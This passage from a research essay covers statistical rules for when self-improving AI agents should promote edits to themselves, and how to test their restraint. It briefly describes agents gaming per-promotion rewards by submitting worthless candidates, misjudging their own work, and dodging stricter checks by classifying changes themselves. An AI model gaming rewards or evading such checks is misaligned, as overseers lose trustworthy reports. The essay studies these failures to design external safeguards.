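I × (N/I)^((α − 1)/2) = N^((α − 1)/2) × I^((3 − α)/2)

This grows with the number of ideas if α is below 3, which favors many small tests, and shrinks if α is above 3, which favors a few large ones. The exact result applies when data is very scarce and the average idea does harm.

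Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. They calculate that a test with 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Spreading the same users over 20% more ideas would raise the total gain by about 18%. In some areas, Bing could have found these extra ideas among the roughly 20% it rejected after offline checks, which seemed to predict live results poorly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reports the same general conclusion.

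The Bing results differ by metric. For two long-run metrics, which the engineers consider more important, α was about 4, so large tests would be better. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying their estimates to smaller or newer products. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) shows how little a small test can reveal about ordinary design changes, such as rounded buttons or a field for coupon codes. Its eight experiments had a median of 2.4 million users but still lacked the power to measure effects on revenue per user or purchase rates.

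Running many small tests does not require accepting weak results. The average idea at Bing slightly reduced the success of searches, so a smaller test needs a larger measured gain to justify a launch. The recommended strategy is to try many ideas and launch only the outstanding ones. Accepting every idea with a measured gain would mean launching about half of them.

Even without fat tails, the average effect of an agent's ideas influences how many it should test. An agent with 200 tasks could test one idea on all of them or two ideas on 100 each. If its ideas have no effect on average, the expected gain is 0.42 points with one idea and 0.65 with two, if it can adopt both. If the average idea loses 1 point, the expected gain is 0.10 with one idea and 0.08 with two. Sudijono and colleagues also found that many small tests can be best when effects follow a normal distribution.

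### Deriving the threshold from losses

Let c be the cost of switching, in the same units as the gain. With m and t as the mean and spread of true effects and s as the standard error, the shrunken estimate exceeds c when the measured gain x satisfies

x > c + (s²/t²) × (c − m)

With m = 0, t = 2 and s = 3.2, a switching cost of 0.1 points requires a measured gain of 0.4 points, and a switching cost of 1 point requires 3.6. The 5% test sets the right threshold if the switching cost is about 1.5 points. If most ideas do harm, the right threshold can be much stricter than 5%, as in the earlier example, where even a change with no switching cost needed a measured gain of more than 10 points.

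*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) works through an example of a firm with 1,000 branches. The firm's average idea would reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a test on all 1,000 branches cost 1% of revenue, the firm would do best to test on 110 branches and adopt any idea whose result is more than 0.57 standard errors above zero. This would raise expected profit by 0.16% of revenue. A standard power calculation would call for a test on 890 branches, which would lead to an expected loss of 0.54% under the 5% significance rule. With other figures, the power calculation could make the test too small instead.

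So far, gains and losses have counted equally. If they don't, the agent needs to split its estimate into two parts. The expected gain, G, is the average true effect when harmful outcomes count as zero. The expected harm, H, is the average loss when beneficial outcomes count as zero. If E is the shrunken estimate and v is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty, then

H = v × φ(E/v) − E × Φ(−E/v)

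G = E + H

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a value. The 200-task candidate with a measured lead of 4 points has E = 1.12 and v = 1.7, which gives G = 1.38 and H = 0.26. If losses count w times as much as gains, the agent should promote the candidate when

G > c + w × H

With no switching cost, this candidate passes as long as losses count no more than about five times as much as gains.

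*Profit over Proxies* (Pillai and Chandrawat, 2025) uses the same quantities to decide when to stop a test. H is the expected loss from choosing the candidate, and G is the expected loss from keeping the incumbent. The test stops as soon as either falls below a small tolerance. If both do, the versions are too similar for the choice to matter. But the paper suggests a flat prior, which would put H at only 0.16 points for this candidate. An agent that uses such a prior and checks constantly will often stop on a lucky result.

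### Is more data worth the cost?

The agent can also postpone the decision and run more tasks, which helps only if the new results might change its choice. Let d be the difference between the current estimate and the switching cost, and let u be the typical amount by which the new results will move the estimate. If gains and losses count equally, the value of the information is

u × φ(d/u) − |d| × Φ(−|d|/u)

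For this candidate, another 200 tasks would typically move the estimate by 0.8 points. If switching itself loses 0.1 points, the estimate is already well above that loss, so running the extra tasks before deciding would improve the expected result by only 0.037 points. If switching loses 1 point, switching and staying are almost equally good, and the same tasks would improve the expected result by 0.26 points.

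If the agent will handle 100,000 tasks before it next replaces this version, the information is worth 37 additional successes in the first case and about 260 in the second. Scoring both versions on 200 tasks takes 400 runs. If a run costs a tenth of what a success is worth, the test costs the equivalent of 40 successes. The agent should therefore act now in the first case and collect more data in the second.

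### When the threshold should be strict

The case for acting on weak evidence depends on being able to undo a mistake. If an agent can restore the old version within a week, promoting a worse version does a week of harm, while promoting a better one may help for months. If it can't restore the old version, the harm lasts as long as the gain would have. Some losses, such as deleted data or users who leave for good, also far outweigh a gain of the same size.

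The switching cost should also account for the complexity that edits add. Sudijono and colleagues mention this hidden cost as a company launches more features. An agent that accepts half of its worthless edits would add about 50 of them to its instructions in 100 rounds. Each might do no measurable harm, but together they could make the instructions long and hard to check.

Requiring a minimum gain limits this growth. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if every promotion must show a gain of at least γ, k promotions produce a total gain of at least k × γ, within the allowed error rate and as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. With a minimum of 1 percentage point, an agent that starts at a 50% pass rate could make at most 50 promotions.

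False promotions can also misdirect later proposals. In the earlier example, each new idea tested on 200 tasks gains 0.42 points on average, so a harmful promotion that leads the agent to waste its next three tests on refinements loses another 1.3 points. The 200-task candidate has a 25% chance of being harmful, so this adds 0.3 points to the expected loss from promoting it. If switching itself loses nothing, the agent should still promote the candidate, unless a harmful promotion would waste more than ten tests.

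The prior usually gets worse as a loop succeeds. An early version may have obvious faults, so many edits help. Once the version is good, most edits do nothing or cause harm, and m falls below zero. This may explain why greedy acceptance often gained as much as stricter rules when agents had large faults to repair, but did worse when little remained to improve.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) allows for this by estimating one prior for the first round of candidates and another for later rounds. Its rule promotes the candidate with the largest shrunken estimate if both that estimate and the measured gain are positive. The paper compares rules by the value of their decisions on held-out data, not by their nominal error rates.

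### A combined rule

No single source proposes the following rule. It combines parts from several, and the evidence for those parts does not show how well they work together. The rule treats changes that are easy to undo differently from changes that are hard to undo.

1. **Metric and minimum gain.** Before any scores arrive, choose the metric, the smallest gain worth having and the largest acceptable loss on protected metrics such as safety. Decide how easy the change would be to undo.
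2. **Control.** Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, or on random groups of users over the same period. With live users, run the test for at least one full week.
3. **Anytime-valid test.** For a change that is hard to undo, require an anytime-valid test to show an improvement. For a reversible change, use the test only to detect harm.
4. **Error budget.** Charge every attempt at a hard-to-undo change to a fixed error budget, including attempts that fail.
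5. **Shrinkage.** Shrink the measured gain using the record of similar candidates, then promote only if G exceeds c + w × H.
6. **Gradual release.** Start with a small share of tasks or users and increase it in stages.
7. **Control group.** Keep a small share on the old version, and regularly compare the current version with a much older one.
8. **Reversal.** Decide in advance which result will restore the old version, and let code carry out the decision.

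The third step differs from proposals that require strong evidence for every change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, proposes promoting a candidate only if the lower confidence bound on at least one main metric exceeds a minimum gain. The lower bound on every protected metric must also rule out a loss larger than a set maximum. The calculation subtracts an allowance for both sampling noise and errors in the evaluator's scores. This standard is sensible for risky changes, but it would reject many edits that take little effort and are worth trying.

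### The 200-task candidate as a prompt edit

Suppose the candidate with a 4-point lead is a change to the agent's prompt, and restoring the old text takes seconds. Switching itself loses 0.1 points, and losses count the same as gains.

Both versions have already attempted the same tasks, and there is no sign of harm. The expected gain of 1.38 points exceeds the combined loss of 0.36 points from switching and expected harm. The agent should therefore promote the edit without waiting for more data, even though the p-value is 0.13. It can start by using the edited prompt on 10% of its tasks, and keep the old prompt on a small share after the full release.

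The agent also needs a condition for reversing the edit. If the new prompt is 4.5 points behind on the next 200 paired tasks, the combined estimate falls to about −0.1 points, which is enough to justify the effort of switching back. Until then, the record should describe the edit as provisional, so that the agent does not treat it as an established finding when developing later ideas.

This decision depends on the prior. If similar edits have usually done harm, the shrunken estimate may be negative, in which case the agent should keep the old prompt.

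### The same candidate as a change that is hard to undo

Now suppose the agent proposes to convert its long-term memory to a new format and delete the original. The conversion itself counts as 1 point against the change, and losses count five times as much as gains because the agent could not recover the lost information.

The expected gain is still 1.38 points, but the penalty for switching plus the weighted harm is now 1 + 5 × 0.26, or 2.3 points, so the agent should not make the change on this evidence. With 200 tasks, the loss calculation alone would require a lead of about 5.8 points. Rounded up to a whole number of tasks, that is 6 points, the same lead the 5% sign test requires, so a conventional threshold would be about right here.

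More testing is still worthwhile. Testing on another 800 tasks would be worth about 0.5 points, or 500 successes in the earlier example, and would cost the equivalent of 160 successes. With 1,000 tasks in total, a lead of 2 points would be enough under the loss calculation.

The anytime-valid test is stricter. If the agent may attempt five such changes with a total error budget of 5%, each attempt gets 1%. With the mixture test described earlier (τ = 4), the candidate would need to lead by 5.1 points on 1,000 tasks or 3.6 points on 2,000. A candidate that is truly 4 points better would have about a two-in-three chance of passing by 2,000 tasks.

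Not relying on the prior raises the threshold from 2 points to 5.1. The higher threshold seems justified here because agents rarely make such changes and so have few similar results from which to estimate a prior. An agent with a long, reliable record of comparable changes could reasonably depend more on the loss calculation.

It may be better to make the change reversible. If the agent keeps the original memory for a few months and records new information in both formats, it can switch back. This may take fewer resources than the extra testing, and it would let the agent act on weaker evidence.

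### Who should apply the rule?

Putting the rule in the agent's instructions may not be enough. In Liu's tests, one sentence about a 5% level nearly eliminated false claims, but it also made two of the three models miss most real signals. An agent may also know the rule and fail to follow it, as the agents that kept using a broken search tool did. And an agent can't reliably count its earlier attempts if some are missing from its record.

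Lindon argues for a "statistical harness" around agents that run experiments. His example is an agent that investigates a failed software release. It reads the code changes, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, edits the code and runs another canary test, repeating this until the problem is gone. The canary test determines whether the release can go ahead, so the agent does not have to judge its own work.

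In Lindon's proposal, anytime-valid tests let each experiment stop when it has enough evidence of improvement, harm or futility. A canary test may track hundreds of related metrics, and e-values can control the false discovery rate among them without assumptions about how the metrics depend on one another. E-values can also combine evidence from separate experiments. Online false discovery control, which Lindon calls the "governance layer", limits how many false findings the agent accumulates about its users across the whole series of experiments.

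Lindon goes too far in calling formal guarantees "the only protection available". Gradual release, control groups and quick reversal also limit the damage from mistakes, and they still help when the assumptions behind a guarantee fail. His article makes an argument without testing it experimentally, so it doesn't show how much a harness would improve an agent's decisions. But if agents make statistical mistakes unintentionally, as he argues, a check is useful even for an agent that isn't trying to mislead anyone.

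An outside check matters more when the proposer benefits from promotions. Suppose a team, or an agent in training, receives a reward of 10 for each promotion and loses 0.3 for each test. A worthless candidate that passes 5% of the time brings an average reward of 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 lost, so the proposer gains by submitting worthless candidates even though the test is valid.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study how to remove this incentive when the proposer can stop an experiment at any time, and mention experimentation platforms inside technology companies as one setting. The proposer pays a fee at the start and receives a reward that depends on the results. They prove that when the reward comes at the end, no stopping rule gives a proposer with a worthless candidate an expected profit if and only if the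 reward divided by the fee is an e-process.

A company could use test runs as both the stake and the reward. An agent might give up 200 runs to enter a candidate and receive 4,000 if the candidate's evidence reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a worthless candidate succeeds at most 5% of the time, so it earns back at most 200 runs on average. Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards at several levels of evidence. A worthless candidate still earns back no more than the stake on average if the rewards, each divided by its level of evidence, add up to no more than the stake. They cite related work by Nguyen and colleagues that uses access to future tests to influence what proposers submit.

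Such a contract protects the company, but it doesn't ensure that every good candidate gets a test. Evidence for a small real improvement may build so slowly that an impatient proposer doesn't think the reward is worth the fee. The theory also assumes that proposers respond to expected rewards. This is plausible for a company or for an agent trained to win promotions, but less so for a language model that has only been told about the reward.

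Code outside the agent should therefore apply the thresholds and, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine, hold the evaluation data and the error budget. It should also classify changes as reversible or irreversible, because an agent that did this itself could avoid the stricter test. The people responsible for the system should set the switching costs and the weight on losses. The agent can still choose what to test and, as in TRUST, decide before seeing the results how much of the error budget to allocate to each idea.

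## How to test whether an agent shows restraint

A good final score does not show that an agent made careful decisions. In Sun and colleagues' search, greedy acceptance and REUSE both gained about 7.0 points, but greedy acceptance made 75 false promotions and REUSE made none. Counting false promotions isn't enough either, because an agent that never changes anything makes none. One rule that Gao and colleagues tested never accepted a change.

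A test of restraint must count both the bad changes an agent accepts and the good ones it rejects. To know which changes are good, the tester must either set the true effect of each change in advance or measure it far more precisely than the agent can.

### Five conditions

Each condition below isolates a different mistake. In the examples, the agent compares versions on 200 tasks, and two versions get different results on 40 of them.

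| Condition | Example | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No real gain | All 20 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent | Acting on luck |
| One known gain | One of 20 candidates is 6 points better and the rest are worthless | Missing a real improvement among lucky ones |
| Many small gains | Every candidate is 1 point better | Demanding too much evidence |
| Fading gain | From round 10, an alternative leads by 6 points. After ten more rounds, it trails by 2 | Keeping a change after its benefit has gone |
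| Lasting shift | From round 10, the same alternative leads by 6 points for good | Failing to act when conditions have changed |

The known gain should be hard to detect. Removing the harmful instruction in ZayxShawn's main trial raised accuracy by at least 57 points, which almost any rule would detect. A sign test at the 5% significance level has an even chance of detecting a gain of about 6 points.

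The strict sign test misses most small improvements. It promotes a candidate that is 1 point better only 8% of the time, while greedy acceptance promotes it 56% of the time. If an agent tries 50 such candidates and their gains add up, it gains about 4 points with the sign test and about 28 with greedy acceptance.

The fading gain and the lasting shift start identically, so an agent can't tell at first which one it faces. Adopting the alternative early is not a mistake in either case. The tester should measure how long the agent takes to adopt the alternative and how long it keeps using it after the advantage has gone.

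Ye (2026) built a branching test of this kind in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. Four models worked with several sets of tools that did the same job, but only one set was reliable at a time. After a shared opening, each run split into three branches, in which the reliable set stayed the same, changed back to an earlier one, or changed to one that had never been reliable. The branch without a change shows what the agent would have done anyway. After the first change to a new set, GPT-5.5 still completed the task on 87% of turns, partly because it kept calling several sets at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed it on 39%.

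Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for calling only reliable tools after every change rose from 0.14 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two of the other models barely improved.

The same instruction would be harmful if failures were due to chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a choice between two tools whose long records showed that one was clearly more reliable. After the better tool failed once by chance, a model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model read it. The new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Telling the model writing the lesson that a single outcome does not prove a decision right or wrong lowered the rate to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed it to recommend no change lowered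 the rate to 3.1%. Nakayashiki did not test these remedies when a failure signalled a real change, so they might also make agents slow to respond to one.

Tests also need to include a real shift, because a stubborn agent can look restrained. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), language models chose between two options with equal rewards, and a model fitted to their behavior suggested that they were slow to learn from results and almost fixed in their choices. Such an agent would make few changes when no better option exists, but it might also fail to switch when one appears.

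### Noise, looks and wording

The tester should run each test condition at different noise levels, for example with 100 and with 800 tasks per comparison, because an agent that reacts to signals as people do could appear well calibrated at one noise level and fail at another. *Detecting Regime Shifts* proposes that people react mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* describes how they then tend to overreact when conditions are stable and signals are noisy, and to underreact when conditions are unstable and signals are precise. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* found the same pattern in forecasts, with larger losses in stable conditions.

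The test should also vary how often the agent can look at the results. In one version it sees them once, and in another it can check as often as it likes. The rise in false promotions from the first version to the second measures how much peeking contributes. When the agent commits to an analysis also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, the models made fewer false claims when they had to commit to each analysis before seeing the next batch of data. When the researchers reran the same analyses on all the data and reported the most significant one, the false-positive rate rose to 8.8–12.1%, depending on the model.

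Finally, the tester should give the agent neutral, encouraging and sceptical instructions, since a single sentence strongly affected the agents in Liu's study. All three must make clear that changing nothing is acceptable. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, likewise scores well-supported null results and positive findings equally.

Two noise levels, two viewing rules and three wordings make 12 versions of each condition. Using the same underlying data sets for every wording and viewing rule makes the comparisons more precise, because an unusually misleading data set then affects both sides of a comparison.

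### What to measure

Suppose a run has R promotions, of which F are false. The proposer offers U real improvements, and the agent accepts A of them. Let E₀ and E be the scores of the first and last versions on the evaluation set, and J₀ and J their scores on the audit set. The last column shows how an agent that never acts would score when conditions stay the same.

| Measure | Formula | Agent that never acts |
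|---|---|---|
| False promotion share | F / R, or 0 if R = 0 | 0 |
| Share of real gains accepted | A / U | 0 |
| Optimism gap | (E − E₀) − (J − J₀) | 0 |
| Largest fall | Largest drop in audit score from any earlier peak | 0 |
| Regret | Audit score of a simple script − audit score of the agent | The script's entire gain |

Only regret and the share of real gains accepted penalize an agent for doing nothing. When no real gain exists, the false promotion share is either 0 or 100%, so the tester should report the false-positive rate instead. This can be the share of worthless candidates promoted or the share of runs with any promotion. The tester must state which, because the second rate grows with the number of candidates in a run.

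An average can also hide large differences between runs. TRUST's false promotion share on the Wikipedia questions with DeepSeek was 10%, with a standard error of 10 points over five runs. Those figures would result if half of the promotions were false in one run and none were false in the other four.

The optimism gap measures how much the evaluation set exaggerates progress, not how many promotions are false. In Sun and colleagues' search with 2,000 examples, testing each candidate at the 5% level led to only 4 false promotions out of 193, but the gap was 0.31 points. Most of the promotions were real improvements with inflated scores. A rule modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine had a gap of only 0.06 points, but it led to 34 false promotions out of about 190 and produced much smaller gains.

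Regret depends on the script, and Karim and Keon chose how often theirs re-tests candidates after seeing which setting worked best on each problem. The script beat all five language models with one re-test per round, but with no re-tests its final choice had a true value of 7.71, slightly below DeepSeek V3.1's 7.76. A fairer test would choose the script's settings on separate practice problems.

### Comparing agents at the same false-positive rate

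An agent may accept more real gains only because it requires less evidence. The tester can check for this, as Liu did, by comparing the agent with an ordinary test that has the same false-positive rate.

Suppose an agent promotes 13% of worthless candidates and 50% of candidates that are 4 points better. It finds more of the improvements than the 5% sign test, which finds 32%, but it also promotes more worthless candidates. If the sign test requires 24 wins out of 40 instead of 26, it promotes the same 13% of worthless candidates as the agent and finds 57% of the improvements. The agent is therefore worse than the sign test at telling the two apart.

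This comparison requires enough false positives to estimate the agent's rate. With the 5% sentence, two of Liu's agents made no false claims in the 80 samples used for matching, so no exact match was possible. Asking agents for probabilities may not solve the problem, because the commercial agents in Liu's main experiments reported success exactly when they gave a probability of at least 50%, and the probability added little information beyond that decision.

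### How many runs are needed?

Suppose an acceptable agent makes a false promotion in 5% of runs without a real gain, and the tester wants an 80% chance of catching one that does so in 10%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent runs needed is roughly

n = {[1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)] / 0.05}² ≈ 150

Here 1.645 sets the 5% level and 0.84 sets the 80% power. An exact test needs about 170 runs, because the number of false promotions must be a whole number. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect, and 27 are enough to tell a 20% rate from 5%. Liu's test was smaller, with 110 samples without a signal. With the 5% sentence, Claude Opus 5.5 made false claims in 3% of them, but the 95% interval extends to 8%, so its true rate could still exceed 5%.

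Repeating an agent on the same data set does not provide a new independent run, since a misleading data set can fool it every time. If ρ is the correlation between the agent's decisions on one data set, then k repeated runs are worth only

k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

independent runs. Liu ran agents three times on each of 40 data sets and estimated how much of the variation came from differences between runs. The results imply a ρ of about 0.74 for Opus and 0.54 for GPT-6.1 Terra. For Opus, 150 runs made up of three on each of 50 data sets would be worth about 60 independent runs. Even unlimited repeats on those data sets would be worth only about 68.

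The same number of runs with one known gain would measure the agent's detection rate with a standard error of at most about 4 points. Results from far fewer runs can be misleading. ZayxShawn's greedy rule had a false promotion share of 42% in one set of runs and 53% in another, although the only setting that changed was PACE's error threshold. The greedy rule does not use that threshold, so the difference must come from which runs were included.

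### How large must the audit set be?

If the tester doesn't know a candidate's true effect, an audit set has to supply the label. Let d be the share of tasks on which two versions disagree, and m the distance between the true effect and the cut-off for calling a promotion real. For small effects, the label is right 95% of the time if the audit set contains about

n = d × (1.645 / m)²

tasks. With a cut-off at zero, an effect of 1 point in either direction has m = 0.01. But a change with no effect would then still look like a gain almost half of the time, however large the audit set. To separate a 1-point gain from no effect, the cut-off should be half a point, which makes m = 0.005.

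| What the audit must distinguish | Tasks needed, d = 10% | Tasks needed, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-point gain from a 1-point loss | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| A 1-point gain from no effect | 10,800 | 21,600 |

With 300 tasks, as in Gao and colleagues' audits, labels are this reliable only for effects of about 3 points or more, even when d is 10%.

The acceptance rule must also not use the audit data. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the agent's own tests for debugging, hidden tasks for deciding whether to accept a change, and a further evaluation only for reporting. If the agent or the rule uses that last evaluation to make decisions, the evaluation's scores can become inflated too.

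### Can restraint be trained?

Wellocate can also be used to train agents. The agent's reward is the true value of the candidate it names at the end, so a lucky reading doesn't increase the reward by itself. Karim and Keon used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network on computer-generated problems. The network's choices were 0.10 to 0.25 units better than those of all five language models on the computer-generated problem they had given the models, but 1.69 units worse than GPT-6.1 Sol's on the scrambled GB1 protein data.

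The network had learned to search but not to confirm its results. It used only 0.3% of its orders to re-test its three leading candidates, and most of its repeat orders replaced failed measurements. It re-tested about 9% of the time whether the noise was half or double the usual level. When 2% of readings were falsely inflated to three times their true value, the best script re-tested its leading candidate three times per round. The network did not adapt, and its advantage over random ordering fell from 0.40 to 0.09 units.

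The reward may have been too weak to teach the agent when to re-test. In Karim and Keon's simulations, the best number of re-tests outperformed the next best by no more than two standard errors in 16 of 18 settings. Another version, trained partly on real protein data, developed the opposite habit. When tested on a different protein, it used 68% of its measurements on re-tests and did little better than random ordering. With a stronger bonus for exploration during training, it re-tested only 3% of the time and did much better.

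*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found a related problem in bandit tasks. Models trained to imitate a rule that gives uncertain options extra chances could abandon an option too early after a few poor results, even though they often earned more than the rule itself.

These studies suggest that rewarding good outcomes does not reliably teach restraint. A training environment would need enough problems where overreacting badly hurts performance, and others where waiting does. Training only on problems where no change brings a real gain would teach an agent never to act. The test should use problems kept out of training, so that an agent can't pass by memorising how often changes helped during training.

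### What existing tests lack

| Condition | Closest existing test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No real gain | ZayxShawn's noisy loops and Liu's samples without a signal | The loops had three runs per model, and Liu's agents made only one final decision |
| One known gain | ZayxShawn's planted instruction and Liu's weak predictor | The planted gain was very large, and Liu did not test a loop |
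| Many small gains | Wu and colleagues' simulation of weak improvements | It tested fixed rules, not an agent's own decisions |
| Fading gain | Ye's changes back to an earlier set of tools | No candidate won a promotion and then gradually lost its advantage |
| Lasting shift | Ye's changes to a new set of tools | Agents chose tools instead of deciding on promotions |

Wellocate covers neither of the last two conditions, because its candidates' true values never change. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) simulates a company whose business conditions worsen after several good years. Most agents failed around that time because they had saved too little cash. This tests whether agents prepare for a downturn, but not whether they can distinguish a downturn from a few bad months.

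In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark for changing environments, agents choose among four actions of increasing strength, and a hidden score determines which is best. A test of restraint could use the same scale to show whether an agent reacts too strongly or too weakly, instead of recording only whether it acted.

Testing single decisions can be inexpensive. Nakayashiki's main run used about 124,000 model calls and cost $543. Full loops cost more because every candidate needs many evaluations, but a tester could generate the scores from known effects and call the agent only for decisions. This would make it practical to run the fading gain and the lasting shift hundreds of times.
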